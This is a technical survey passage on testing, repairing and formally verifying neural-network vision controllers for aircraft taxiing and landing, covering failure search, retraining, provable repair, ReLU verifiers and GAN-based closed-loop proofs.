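The team wrote the program for the third set by hand after looking at their graphs. VerifAI can also produce such a program automatically, using cross-entropy sampling. In outline, this method divides the range of each quantity into intervals and gives each interval a probability. After some runs, it checks how often each interval occurs among the runs with bad scores and shifts the probabilities toward those frequencies for the next runs.

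Suppose that on a 2,000 m runway, 90% of runs starting in one 200 m stretch fail, compared with 10% of runs starting elsewhere. At first, 10 of every 100 runs start in that stretch. Those runs produce 9 failures and the other 90 produce another 9, so the stretch accounts for half of all failures. If the sampler then starts half of its runs there, every 100 runs produce 45 failures from runs starting there and 5 from the rest, and the stretch's share rises to 90%. Real samplers usually make only part of this shift at each step, so that a few unlucky runs don't decide the outcome.

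The guided search that found the crossing without a map used this method on the first retrained network. The sampler gave 79% of the probability to the 200 m around the crossing, 16% to the 200 m before that, and 5% to the first 200 m of the runway. These three stretches were exactly where the network did worst. Everywhere else combined received about 1%.

As the example shows, the percentages exaggerate the differences between stretches. A stretch with 79% of the probability may not contain 79% of the failures in ordinary use. The search can also almost stop sampling a stretch with a moderate failure rate, and a training set drawn from the learned probabilities would then contain hardly any images of it.

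### Adding failure images made the network worse

The study's appendix describes a more direct attempt to train on failures. The team added 20% more images to the first retrained network's training set and the validation set used to check its progress. They then trained it for 20 more epochs, or passes through the training images. They compared three kinds of extra images.

| Extra images | Met the requirement |
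|---|---|
| None (the network before further training) | 82% |
| Ordinary images from the original program | 85% |
| Images from the learned failure conditions | 82% |
| Images from the crossing, 1,350 to 1,550 m | 73% |

The fair comparison is with the network that scored 85%, since it also had more images and more training. The network retrained with images from the learned failure conditions scored 3 percentage points lower than that, and the one retrained with images of the crossing scored 12 points lower, which was worse than before the extra training.

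The paper gives no reason, so any explanation is conjecture. The numbers don't fit well with the idea that images of the crossing crowded out the others, because a 200 m stretch around the crossing supplied about a quarter of the images in both versions. In the version that reached 86%, half of the images came from 400 m of runway, so the 200 m stretch supplied about half of those. In the version that fell to 73%, such a stretch supplied 10% of the old images and all the new ones, which together made up a quarter of the total.

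The team did train the two versions differently. They trained the better one on a completely new set of images and validated it on ordinary ones. The worse one had already converged when they added the new images, and its validation set also included extra images of the crossing. This may have steered training toward weights that improved performance at the crossing but harmed it elsewhere.

The images themselves may also be a cause. With the painted lines hidden, a picture of the crossing contains little information about the aircraft's position. A network can fit such pictures by relying on accidental details, which may cause errors elsewhere. Chance may also have contributed, because two trainings with the same recipe rarely produce identical networks, and the paper reports only one result per recipe. Repeating each training a few times would show how much of the 12 points is due to chance.

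### Finding every unsafe starting point

Chakraborty and Bansal collect failures in a different way, by calculating backward from the runway edge. They assign each starting point a value, which is the smallest margin the aircraft will have during the run:

V = the minimum, over the run, of 10 − |p|

Here p is the cross-track error in meters, and the runway edge is 10 m from the centerline. If the aircraft's greatest distance from the centerline is 7 m, V is 3. If that distance is 12 m, V is −2, and the starting point is unsafe.

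The method can avoid simulating every run because V is the smaller of the aircraft's present margin and V at the point where its steering takes it a moment later. The calculation starts at the end of the period, when V equals the present margin, and works back in small time steps. In continuous time this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which standard software solves on a grid. Each grid point needs only one picture, because the steering command there is the same for every run that passes through it.

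The grid points were 0.22 m apart across the runway, 1.5 m apart along it and 0.56° apart in heading, so a failure region smaller than this spacing can lie between them undetected.

Chakraborty and Bansal also repeated the calculation with perfect estimates in place of the network's. Some starting points remained unsafe because an aircraft near the runway's edge and pointing outward can't turn in time, and no retraining can change that. The network's errors made other starting points unsafe, especially near the edges with the aircraft turned away from the centerline, where little of the runway is in view. The unsafe region was also larger to the right of the centerline, because the wing-mounted camera has a narrower view of the runway from that side. Moving the camera might help more with these failures than retraining would.

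### Retraining on the collected failures

The grid requires a lot of computation when the time of day and the clouds vary too. In a follow-up paper, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network to approximate V for any position, heading, time of day and type of cloud. During training, they penalized violations of the same Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They trained a separate network for each of five runways, using about a million samples, because a single network for all five didn't train stably. The whole procedure took about 15 hours, compared with about 19 for a grid. The network only estimates the unsafe region, so a starting point it marks as safe could still be unsafe.

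They then took images from the unsafe region at Grant County in clear weather, in the morning and at night. They labeled each image with the true position and heading, added the images to the public dataset used to train the original taxiing network, and trained that network further with the same settings. The unsafe region shrank by 20%. At Atlanta's airport, where none of the added images were taken, the average estimation error fell by 10% over 125 random runs.

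The retrained network did worse than the original from some starting points at Atlanta. It also failed where another runway merges from the right, which the added images didn't show. The team had to duplicate failure images until there were enough to influence the training, while keeping enough safe ones to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities during later training.

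This result looks better than the one from the VerifAI appendix, but the two are hard to compare because they concern different networks and measures of success. Chakraborty and colleagues also don't report results for a comparison network trained on the same number of additional ordinary images. In the VerifAI experiment, adding such images alone raised the success rate by 3 points, so some of the 20% could come from more data and training.

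*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) proposed using the collected failures for a guard that handles such images during operation, without changing the network. In the follow-up paper, a guard that slows the aircraft whenever it detects a dangerous image cut the share of unsafe starting points by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%.

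### Repair with a guarantee

Retraining lowers the average error on the training images, and engineers learn only afterward whether it fixed a particular failure. Other methods start from the failure they need to fix. *AIREPAIR* (2022) lists changing the weights directly and adding to the network's structure as alternatives to retraining. Some methods of both kinds guarantee their result.

Suppose an engineer has 50 pictures of the crossing and wants the estimate for each to be within 1.5 m of the truth. If the engineer changes only the last layer, the estimate for each picture is a weighted sum of fixed numbers. The requirement becomes two linear inequalities per picture, 100 in all. A standard solver finds weights that satisfy them all, or proves that no such weights exist.

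*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the idea to infinitely many inputs, such as every blend of a clear picture and a foggy one. A ReLU network divides its inputs into flat-sided regions and is linear within each one. If its output stays within the limits at a region's corners, it does so everywhere inside the region, so the method only has to check the corners. Ordinary weight changes would also move the corners, so the method uses one set of weights to determine the regions and edits a second set, which computes the output.

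Such a guarantee covers only the inputs that the engineer listed. Because every input passes through the same weights, a change that fixes one estimate can spoil another. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives a small example in which raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects one input but makes the network misclassify another that it had classified correctly. The paper's method therefore also minimizes the error on the original training data. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that acts only around the faulty inputs.

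Researchers have tried guaranteed repair on aircraft networks that give collision-avoidance advice, which read five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, rather than images. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) divided the inputs of 36 such networks into regions and repaired 98.46% of the regions. For the rest, it suggests raising an alarm during flight.

No published study up to late 2026 seems to have applied guaranteed weight editing to a taxiing or landing network, so how much it would reduce accuracy elsewhere on the runway is unknown. Repairing a list of pictures should be feasible, at least for the small taxi network with its 128 input pixels. But repairing 50 pictures of a crossing gives little assurance that the network will handle the next picture of that crossing correctly.

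Santa Cruz and colleagues avoid repair by training an estimator from the start to meet a proven error bound, using the known shape of ground markings. Their bound requires the whole marking to be visible, so it would not help at a crossing that hides the paint.

### Training with a proof tool in the loop

The closest experiment on taxiing is in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The aircraft in the experiment is taxiing, although the abstract describes the task as landing. The team started with a network that steered well in simulation and retrained it to make its safety easier to prove. A learned camera model supplied 8×16 images.

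The training balanced two aims. One was to keep the steering close to the original network's. The other was to narrow the gap between the upper and lower limits that a proof tool calculated for how far the aircraft could be from the centerline after a number of steps. Training returned most often to the starting points where the limits were widest, and it began with short runs and gradually lengthened them.

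After retraining, the team ran the proof tool on 2,000 random starting points and measured the share it could prove safe. A statistical formula converts that share into a lower limit on the share of all starting points from the same distribution that are safe. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 3 percentage points below the measured share, so even a perfect score would guarantee safety for only about 97% of starting points. The retrained network scored clearly higher on this measure than networks trained with three other methods, and it kept its ordinary performance over 100 test runs.

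This is still retraining, because there is no guarantee in advance that a given starting point will become safe. But it addresses a weakness of training on failure images, which improves the network's individual estimates and only indirectly affects where the aircraft goes.

Guaranteeing the repair of a whole control loop is harder than correcting single outputs, because a correction can come too late. At 5 m/s, an aircraft 9.5 m from the centerline and pointing 20° outward crosses the 10 m edge in about 0.3 seconds, whatever the network estimates, so the repair has to change the steering earlier in the run. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) correct a controller's behavior at one unsafe state in *Safe-by-Repair* while preserving a set of states already proved safe, but they tested this on a simple model of a car.

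*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works backward from a failed proof. It looks for a different action at the point of failure that would keep the system safe, and if there is none, it goes back one time step and tries again. It then changes the controller only in the small regions where it found a better action, and proves the result safe. In a cruise-control test, this changed about 8% of the controller's actions. Fine-tuning on the failures until the proof succeeded changed 48% for one type of controller and 97% for another. These controllers take a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, and the team describes scaling to larger systems as the main challenge.

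### Why a repaired network needs a new proof

A proof about a network holds only for one set of weights, so it no longer applies after retraining, even for parts of the runway that the engineers never meant to change. This matters in practice because both retraining studies reported losses elsewhere on the runway.

A repair that guarantees better estimates for certain images still does not prove that the closed loop is safe. The changed estimates steer the aircraft to different places, where the camera may take images it has never taken before. The new check therefore has to cover whole runs, including those that previously went well. If the check relies on simulation, it also has to include new conditions, because success on the repaired examples is weak evidence of success on others.

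Some repair methods can prevent the repaired network from being verified. In the cruise-control test, Kresse and colleagues also added a local patch to an ordinary neural network. The patch changed only 1.2% of the network's actions, far fewer than fine-tuning did. But their proof tool didn't support the patched network's structure, so they could not establish whether it was safe.

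## Proofs about the network by itself

The simplest proofs show only that no image in a stated set can make the network produce an unacceptable output. They leave out the aircraft and its movement.

### How a verifier works

Most verifiers handle networks of ReLUs. For a given image, each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. If we fix which ones are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard software can find its largest value over a set of inputs. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Even the small taxi network, with only 32 ReLUs, has up to 2^32 combinations, or about 4.3 billion.

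A toy network shows how a verifier avoids checking them all. Suppose it reads one number x, the change in brightness of a patch of the image, which lies between −1 and 1. Two ReLUs process x, and their sum y is the resulting shift in the cross-track estimate, in meters:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

An engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 1.5 m. The crudest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each neuron separately. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that y lies between 0 and 2 m, and the proof fails. The true maximum is 1 m because the two ReLUs can't both be on, but the separate ranges don't capture that.

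The verifier can now split the problem into cases. If the first ReLU is on, x is at least zero, so the second ReLU outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If the first is off, y = −x, which is also at most 1. The proof needs only two cases instead of four because fixing the first ReLU also settles the second. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.8 m, the first case would have produced a counterexample, x = 1.

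Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. When a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining the end points of its graph on that interval. Adding the lines for both ReLUs gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel because the lines express both neurons' bounds in terms of their shared input x, which the separate ranges leave out.

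Many verifiers hand the remaining cases to a solver as a mixed-integer program, in which each undecided ReLU gets a variable a that must be 0 for off or 1 for on. For the input range above, the output h must satisfy four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a, h ≤ z + 1 − a

When a = 1, the conditions force h to equal z, and when a = 0, they force h to be zero. The solver looks for values that satisfy all the conditions but violate the requirement. If there are none, the requirement holds.

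Marabou, the tool Julian and colleagues used in their stress tests, works more like a program for solving logic puzzles. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes how Marabou first finds numbers that satisfy the linear conditions, then corrects any ReLU whose output doesn't match its input. If the same ReLU keeps needing correction, Marabou splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU "on" and one with it "off". Wu and colleagues improved the choice of splits by preferring ReLUs whose input range is centered near zero. If the range runs from −1 to 9, the "off" case is usually easy, but the "on" case is almost as hard as the original problem.

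Given enough time, both kinds of search end in a proof or a counterexample. But the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

Wu and colleagues tested Marabou on two variants of the small taxi network, one with 128 input pixels and 176 ReLUs and one with 2,048 pixels and 128 ReLUs. In each of 200 queries, Marabou had to determine whether changing every pixel of one image by up to one, two or four of the 255 brightness steps could push the cross-track estimate 3 m or 9 m too high. With an hour and eight processor cores per query, they obtained 149 proofs and 35 counterexamples, and 16 queries remained open. These figures don't measure how robust the networks are, because the team chose the limits to get a mixture of outcomes. Even the stricter limit of 3 m is twice as far as Boeing allows the aircraft to stray.

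### Two object detectors

Industrial networks are much larger. In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied the Venus verifier to two networks that Boeing had developed for DARPA's Assured Autonomy program (*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*). Venus, built at Imperial College London, uses mixed-integer programs.

The first network detects obstacles in 255×255-pixel color images and has about 100,000 neurons. Boeing trained it to recognize vehicles and people and to report anything else as a novel object. Boeing tested its ability to report novel objects with airplanes, which were not in the training images. The network was wrong about 30% of the time overall. At first Venus ran out of memory or time, so the team rewrote Venus's encoding to take advantage of how each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the layer before.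 They then picked 20 images that the network classified correctly and gave Venus two hours for each query.

| Largest change to any pixel | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The perfect score in the first row applies only to very small changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004. A change of 0.0001 is a fortieth of a step, so no other 8-bit image is within that distance of the original. At 0.01, or two and a half steps, Venus found a counterexample for half the images, including one of a vehicle that the network then reported as a novel object. The team notes that more time would settle the remaining queries, since Venus is a complete verifier, but how much more is unknown.

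Airbus has a similar but much smaller network for recognizing aircraft, vehicles and people during taxiing. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues checked it with Marabou in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024). The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and reads 32×32 grayscale images. The images come from cameras on real aircraft, which is unusual in this field. The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the team tried to prove that it was robust around each of those 1,145 images.

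It tolerated changes in lighting well. For 958 (87%) of the 1,097 images on which the analysis finished, changing the brightness uniformly by up to half the full range could not alter the answer. When each pixel could change independently, by only 0.05, the team proved robustness for 235 images (21%).

The network is more robust to brightness changes than to noise. Elboher and colleagues find this reassuring because weather and light are hard to predict, but it follows partly from how the two are defined. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, while noise can add a different number to each of the 1,024 pixels. The noise set for 0.05 therefore contains every brightness change up to 0.05 and many other patterns, so no network can be less robust to brightness than to noise of the same size.

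### A network that reads eight numbers

The second Boeing network in the Venus study helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. Its inputs are eight numbers rather than images: the position (two coordinates), heading and speed of both the landing aircraft and another vehicle, the intruder. The network estimates the probability of a collision, and if that exceeds 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing and goes around for another attempt.

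Kouvaros and colleagues took 50 situations that led to a collision in Boeing's simulator and 50 that did not, all of which the network had classified correctly. They then let all eight inputs vary by up to a set amount. The network still classified all 50 safe situations as safe for every amount tested, up to 1.5. Of the 50 collision situations, 48 were robust to variations of up to 0.5, 47 to variations of up to 1 and 45 to variations of up to 1.5. Each proof took less than a second, compared with about 40 minutes for the image detector at the smallest radius.

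The team also varied one input at a time, by up to 1. The network's warning could disappear in three of 50 cases when the intruder's speed varied, and in one of 50 for each of the other seven inputs. This suggests the speed sensor deserves attention, but a difference of two cases is weak evidence. The paper gives no units for the variations, so they can't be converted to meters or knots.

Some of these failures may not be errors, because local robustness requires the same answer throughout the region around an example, even where the correct answer changes. For example, if the intruder moves more slowly, it may never reach the aircraft's path, in which case the network should not give a warning.

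### Rules mined from neuron values

Kadron and colleagues tried to find larger regions in which a network behaves consistently. They recorded which neurons in Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet were on for each of 13,885 images. They then used a tool called Prophecy to learn rules that link those patterns to good or bad estimates, using decision trees, which sort examples through a series of yes-or-no tests.

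Under one rule, the cross-track estimate is within 1 m of the truth if five particular neurons in a late layer are off. It held for 1,792 of the images. Another rule predicts an error of more than 1 m when two particular neurons are on and five are off. Neuron 53 is off in the first rule and on in the second. In all, the team extracted 396 rules for correct estimates and 418 for wrong ones, each supported by at least ten images.

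The rules also helped explain the errors. The team computed which pixels most affected the neurons in a rule and averaged the result over consecutive images. For a rule that predicted good estimates, the important pixels lay between the aircraft's nose and the centerline, the area an engineer would want the network to use. For the rule that predicted bad estimates, the method highlighted a blue line on the pavement in one sequence and nothing in another. The blue line probably caused the bad estimates in the first sequence, and the network may have detected no useful features in the second.

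None of the rules for the 24-layer network has a proof, because Marabou could not handle the network's ELUs, which curve smoothly for negative inputs instead of cutting off at zero. The team trained a ReLU network on the same data, but its accuracy was poor, so they tested the rules on 2,777 new images instead. When a rule predicted a bad estimate, it was right more than 70% of the time. The rules are therefore useful as warnings, despite some false alarms, and a later study used them as guards during operation.

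The team did obtain proofs for the small taxi network. They took sequences of consecutive images that matched the same rule and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. They then used Marabou to try to prove that the cross-track estimate stayed within 10 m for every image within those limits that matched the rule. This succeeded for 33 of 111 sequences of at least five images, and the longest proved sequence had 17 images. They got no proofs for sequences chosen at random instead of by rule, so the rules evidently group images that the network processes alike.

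These regions are larger than the neighborhood of a single image, but the proofs limit only the size of the estimate, not its error. Kadron and colleagues concluded that it may be better to start with a small network that a tool can verify and add complexity only as needed.

### Locating points on the runway

For landing, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues extended Venus to a much larger Boeing network in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023). The network has 75 layers, about two million weights and 1.6 million non-linear elements. It locates 16 known points on the runway, including the four corners and eight points on the touchdown markings. It produces one heatmap per point, and the brightest pixel gives the point's location. A conventional calculation then works out the aircraft's pose from these locations.

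The requirement allowed none of the 16 points to move by even one pixel. The team tested it on 20 images, with three hours per query.

| Change to the image | Largest size | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent pixel noise | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
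| Independent pixel noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The brightness and contrast results are informative because a change of 0.05 is about 13 brightness steps, which could easily happen in flight. Two of the images failed at a tenth of a step. The successful noise proofs, however, cover changes that no camera could produce. The software shrinks each photograph from 4000×3096 pixels to 112×112, so about 1,000 camera pixels go into each of the network's input pixels. If the software averages them, changing one camera pixel by one brightness step shifts the average by about 0.000004, which is 400 times the noise covered by the proofs.

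The network did better when the noise affected only small areas around the 16 points, as might happen if something hid part of the runway. It was robust for all 20 images when the areas were 2 pixels across and the noise was at most 0.01, but for none when the areas were 64 pixels across.

*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) criticizes this study for checking the network in isolation and for covering only very slight changes. The first objection matters because a pilot or autopilot needs to know the error in meters. Shrinking the photograph also makes each of the network's pixels cover about 36×28 of the original pixels, so a point can stay in the same pixel and still be imprecise.

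The number of points affects how far one misplaced point shifts the estimated position. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates the largest position error that could escape a consistency check on the points. At 1 km from the runway, this limit for error along the approach path falls from over 400 m with four points to about 32 m with 20.

The error in the estimated position also depends on how the points move together, which checking each corner separately doesn't capture. In the earlier example of a 45 m runway seen from 3 km away, shifting one near corner outward by a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 200 m. Shifting both near corners one pixel to the right keeps the width the same and moves the estimated position only about 3 m sideways.

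Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, therefore verify all the points jointly. An engineer writes linear limits on the combined errors, and a mixed-integer program searches for heatmaps that violate them. The images come from a set that contains one original, several altered versions and every blend of them. This allows larger and more realistic changes than pixel noise, as long as the engineer can supply the altered versions. In the experiments, the method proved robustness under strict error limits for which checking each point separately failed. The paper's example is a parked airplane, and Boeing's runway network has not yet been checked this way.

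### Finding the runway

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA studied the first step of the landing pipeline in *Verification for Object Detection* (2024). In this step, a network draws the box used to crop the image to the runway. They scored the network's box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover, which gives 0 for separate boxes and 1 for identical ones. They required a score of at least 0.5 after any allowed change to the image.

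In the proof, a verifier first calculates how far each edge of the predicted box could move. The team's method then finds the worst score possible within those ranges. The second step is simple because moving an edge toward its true position always improves the score, wherever the other edges are, so the worst box has every edge at one of its extremes. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a much looser bound because, as in the toy example, it treats connected quantities as independent.

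The team used 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavik in clear weather. With pixel noise of up to 0.0004, the exact calculation raised the share of boxes proved stable from 25% to 97.2%. Doubling the noise to 0.0008 reduced it to 27.8%. For brightness changes, the share was 94.4% at 0.004 (one brightness step) and 66.7% at two steps. These percentages are lower limits, because the verifier used bounds and did not split cases, so some boxes it could not prove stable may still be stable.

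Proofs failed more often when the aircraft was far from the runway. The true boxes covered between 70 and 706 pixels, and an error of a few pixels worsens the match much more for a small box than for a large one.

The 0.5 threshold is also lenient. A box of the right size can shift sideways by a third of its width and still score 0.5, and the crop may then cut off one side of the runway, including two of its corners. Cohen and colleagues combine their result with the proofs about runway points by taking the smaller of the two noise limits, 0.00000001, as the limit for both steps together, which they call a naive combination. But if the box shifts, the second network receives a different crop, and its proof covers only slight changes to the original one. A sound combination would have to include every crop that the first step might produce.

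### How large a network a verifier can handle

The table compares the results for independent pixel noise. The requirements differ, so it gives only a rough picture.

| Network | Approximate size | Noise limit | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small taxiing networks | 128 and 176 ReLUs | 0.004 to 0.016 | 149 of 200 queries |
| Airbus taxiing classifier | 8,000 ReLUs | 0.05 | 21% of images |
| Boeing obstacle detector | 100,000 neurons | 0.001 | 6 of 20 images |
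| Airbus runway detector | 920,000 ReLUs | 0.0004 | 97% of boxes |
| Boeing runway-point network | 1.6 million non-linear elements | 0.00000001 | 20 of 20 images |

The figure for the runway detector follows from its published layer sizes, which also imply about 17 million weights, although the team calls it a toy model. Verifiers can now process networks with millions of weights, and Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet would probably not be too large if it used ReLUs. It is harder to prove anything about changes big enough to matter. Bounds widen from layer to layer, and in a large network they soon become too wide to use unless the set of images is tiny.

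### From a robust network to a safe aircraft

Such proofs do not by themselves show that the aircraft will taxi safely. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents a tool that finds the pixels a network's estimate depends on. For a taxiing network that reads 27×54 pixels, the tool proves that changing all the other pixels by up to 5% cannot move the cross-track estimate beyond a chosen limit. The paper infers from this that with modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather, "taxiing will not be compromised".

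The proof doesn't support this, because it holds only if the important pixels stay exactly the same, and a change in the weather alters all of them. The tool normally marks a pixel as important because it has found a case where changing that pixel along with the unimportant ones breaks the limit.

A proof that covered every pixel would still apply only near the chosen images. The shadow that caused errors in the TaxiNet version tested by Fremont and colleagues is far outside any such neighborhood. A shadow that darkens part of the picture by 0.2 makes a change 50 times the smallest one that the taxiing queries covered. The runway crossing is a different scene. Even ordinary movement takes the image outside the neighborhood within a frame or two, because a painted edge moving across a pixel can turn it from dark gray to nearly white.

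Local robustness proofs also don't cover how errors add up over time. Even if a proof showed that noise can't shift the cross-track estimate by more than 3 m for any image on the runway, it wouldn't rule out a constant 3 m offset, which would keep the aircraft 3 m from the centerline.

The reverse inference fails as well, because a counterexample for one image may be harmless in the loop.

Local robustness is still useful to check. Engineers can use it to compare two candidate networks on the same images, or to confirm that sensor noise of a known size cannot change an estimate by more than the controller can tolerate. They can also use the counterexamples to find where a network is fragile, as with the two runway images that failed at a tenth of a brightness step.

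Verifiers are most useful for networks that take only a few numbers as input, because an engineer can then state a requirement for whole ranges of positions and speeds. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues also tested Marabou on four safety requirements for each of 45 collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, and it resolved 176 of the 180 queries. Boeing's landing-rejection network has only eight inputs, so it would be a good candidate for the same kind of verification.

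## Proofs about taxiing with a learned model of the camera

A proof about the whole taxiing loop has to account for every image the camera could produce at every position, but local robustness covers only images close to a few recorded ones. In 2021, Katz and colleagues trained a second neural network to generate the runway image the camera would produce at a given position and heading. They proved that the small taxi network keeps the aircraft on the runway as long as every camera image is one that the second network can generate.

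### Replacing the camera with a generator

The drawing network is the generator of a conditional generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from genuine images. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. "Conditional" means that both networks also receive the cross-track error p and the heading error θ, so the generator has to produce an image that matches those values. The genuine images were 10,000 X-Plane pictures, reduced to the 8×16 grayscale format of the small taxi network.

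Position and heading don't fully determine the picture, so the generator takes two more inputs, called latent variables. During training, it learns to use them for whatever differences remain between pictures taken at the same p and θ, without anyone assigning them a meaning.

The first generator was a convolutional network with about 2.8 million weights, which would have been hard to analyze. The team trained a simpler network, with about 232,000 weights and only ReLU activations, to imitate its images, and connected this smaller generator's output to the taxi network's input. The combined network takes four numbers (p, θ and the two latent variables) and returns the estimates of p and θ that the controller uses. The generator still passes a 128-pixel image to the taxi network, but a verifier now has to search over four inputs instead of 128 independent pixels.

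Adding a generator to model the camera gives the verifier a larger network to analyze. The generator has about 1,000 ReLUs and the taxi network has 32, so most of the combined network is the camera model.

### From cells to a proof

The next step is to divide the possible states into a 128 × 128 grid of 16,384 cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) repeated the analysis on a grid that extends 11 m to either side of the centerline and 30° either way, so each cell covers about 17 cm by 0.47°.

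For each cell, a verifier finds limits on the steering angle that hold for any position and heading in the cell and any allowed values of the latent variables. The program uses these limits and the equations of motion to compute a box that contains every state the aircraft could be in at the next steering command, then lists the cells that the box touches. Repeating this for the whole grid produces a graph with arrows from each cell to its possible successors, and the rest of the proof uses only this graph.

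The aircraft in the earlier example, 2 m off the centerline and pointing 5° away from it, is in the cell that runs from 1.89 to 2.06 m and from 4.69° to 5.16°. With perfect estimates, the controller would choose a steering angle between −3.8° and −3.5° in this cell. If differences between the images widen this range by 1° each way, the angle lies between −4.8° and −2.5°. One second later, p is then between 2.30 and 2.51 m, and θ is between −0.1° and 2.7°. This box touches two columns and seven rows of the grid, so the cell gets 14 arrows.

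To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, the program works backward. It marks the cells beyond the 10 m edge, then keeps marking every cell with an arrow to a marked cell until there are none left to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never reach the edge. To prove that the aircraft approaches the centerline, the program works forward. It starts with all the cells within 10 m and 10° of the centerline and follows the arrows one step at a time until the set of cells stops changing. After that, every arrow from the set leads back into it, so an aircraft inside can't leave.

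### What the proof established

Katz and colleagues proved both properties. The aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states, including any position between the runway's edges if its heading error is small enough. The set of reachable states shrinks to a small region around the centerline within 16 seconds.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) repeated the analysis with their own tools and found 90% of the cells safe. Better tools could not raise this to 100%, because some starting states are unsafe even with perfect estimates.

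The time to convergence depends on how the program does the calculation. It was 22 seconds when Cai and colleagues re-ran the older method and 20 seconds in the version by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, who attribute small differences from the original to how they handle the motion and bound the network's output. All three versions converge, but at different times, so the 16 seconds is best read as a rough figure.

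Unlike a local robustness proof, this one also covers errors that persist over many images. If the taxi network consistently misjudges the position in generated images, both the steering angle limits and the arrows include that bias. The latent variables can take new values at every step or stay at their worst ones, so the proof covers any sequence of generated images, including rare, harmful ones that the 400 simulated runs by Julian and colleagues could have missed.

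Neither property amounts to Boeing's 1.5 m requirement for TaxiNet, and none of these papers compares the final region with that limit.

### Which images the proof covers

All the training pictures came from one 200 m stretch of runway, which an aircraft moving at 5 m/s crosses in 40 seconds. The proof has no time limit, but it applies to an aircraft on an endless runway that always looks like that stretch. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

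Even for that stretch, the generator may be unable to produce some images that X-Plane would. Katz and colleagues therefore measured recall, the share of genuine images that fall within the generator's range. High recall matters more here than image quality, because generated images that no camera would take make the proof harder but don't invalidate it. But the proof leaves out any camera image that the generator can't produce, and nothing in the calculation reveals the omission.

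Recall is measured on a sample, though, and it needs some tolerance because a generator almost never reproduces an image exactly. It also doesn't measure how well the generator matches a real camera, since the "genuine" images come from the simulator.

After training, the team saw artifacts in some of the generated images and restricted each latent variable to values between −0.8 and 0.8, which narrowed the range of images. This is sensible insofar as it removes images that could never occur, and it also makes the proof easier. But the latent variables have no physical meaning, so it's hard to tell which realistic images were removed along with the artifacts. Later studies of the taxiing benchmark kept this interval. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, also used it for GANs trained on quite different tasks,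 such as balancing a pole, where there is no reason to expect the same interval to be right.

The generator's small number of inputs also limits the images it can produce. For a given position and heading, only two numbers can vary, so the possible images form a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. Almost any small change to a pixel gives an image that the generator cannot produce for that position and heading.

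Akinwande and colleagues compared 1,002 of the published images from the X-Plane simulator with the generator's images of the same states, drawn with both latent variables set to zero. The root-mean-square difference was 0.041 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 10 of the 255 steps. In stress tests by Julian and colleagues, changing each pixel by at most 0.028 was enough to steer the aircraft off the pavement.

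The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the generator's errors weren't chosen to do harm and probably largely cancel out. Better values of the latent variables would also bring some generated images closer to the simulator's. But a typical simulator image differs from the generated version by more than the amount that can be dangerous, so similarity alone can't show that the network would steer the same way for both.

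An obvious remedy is to let every pixel of a generated image vary by a margin and repeat the proof. The margin would have to be at least 0.04 to include a typical simulator image at these settings. Since changes of only 0.028 produced the known failures, such a proof would probably fail for many starting states. A closer match between the generator and the simulator would allow a smaller margin.

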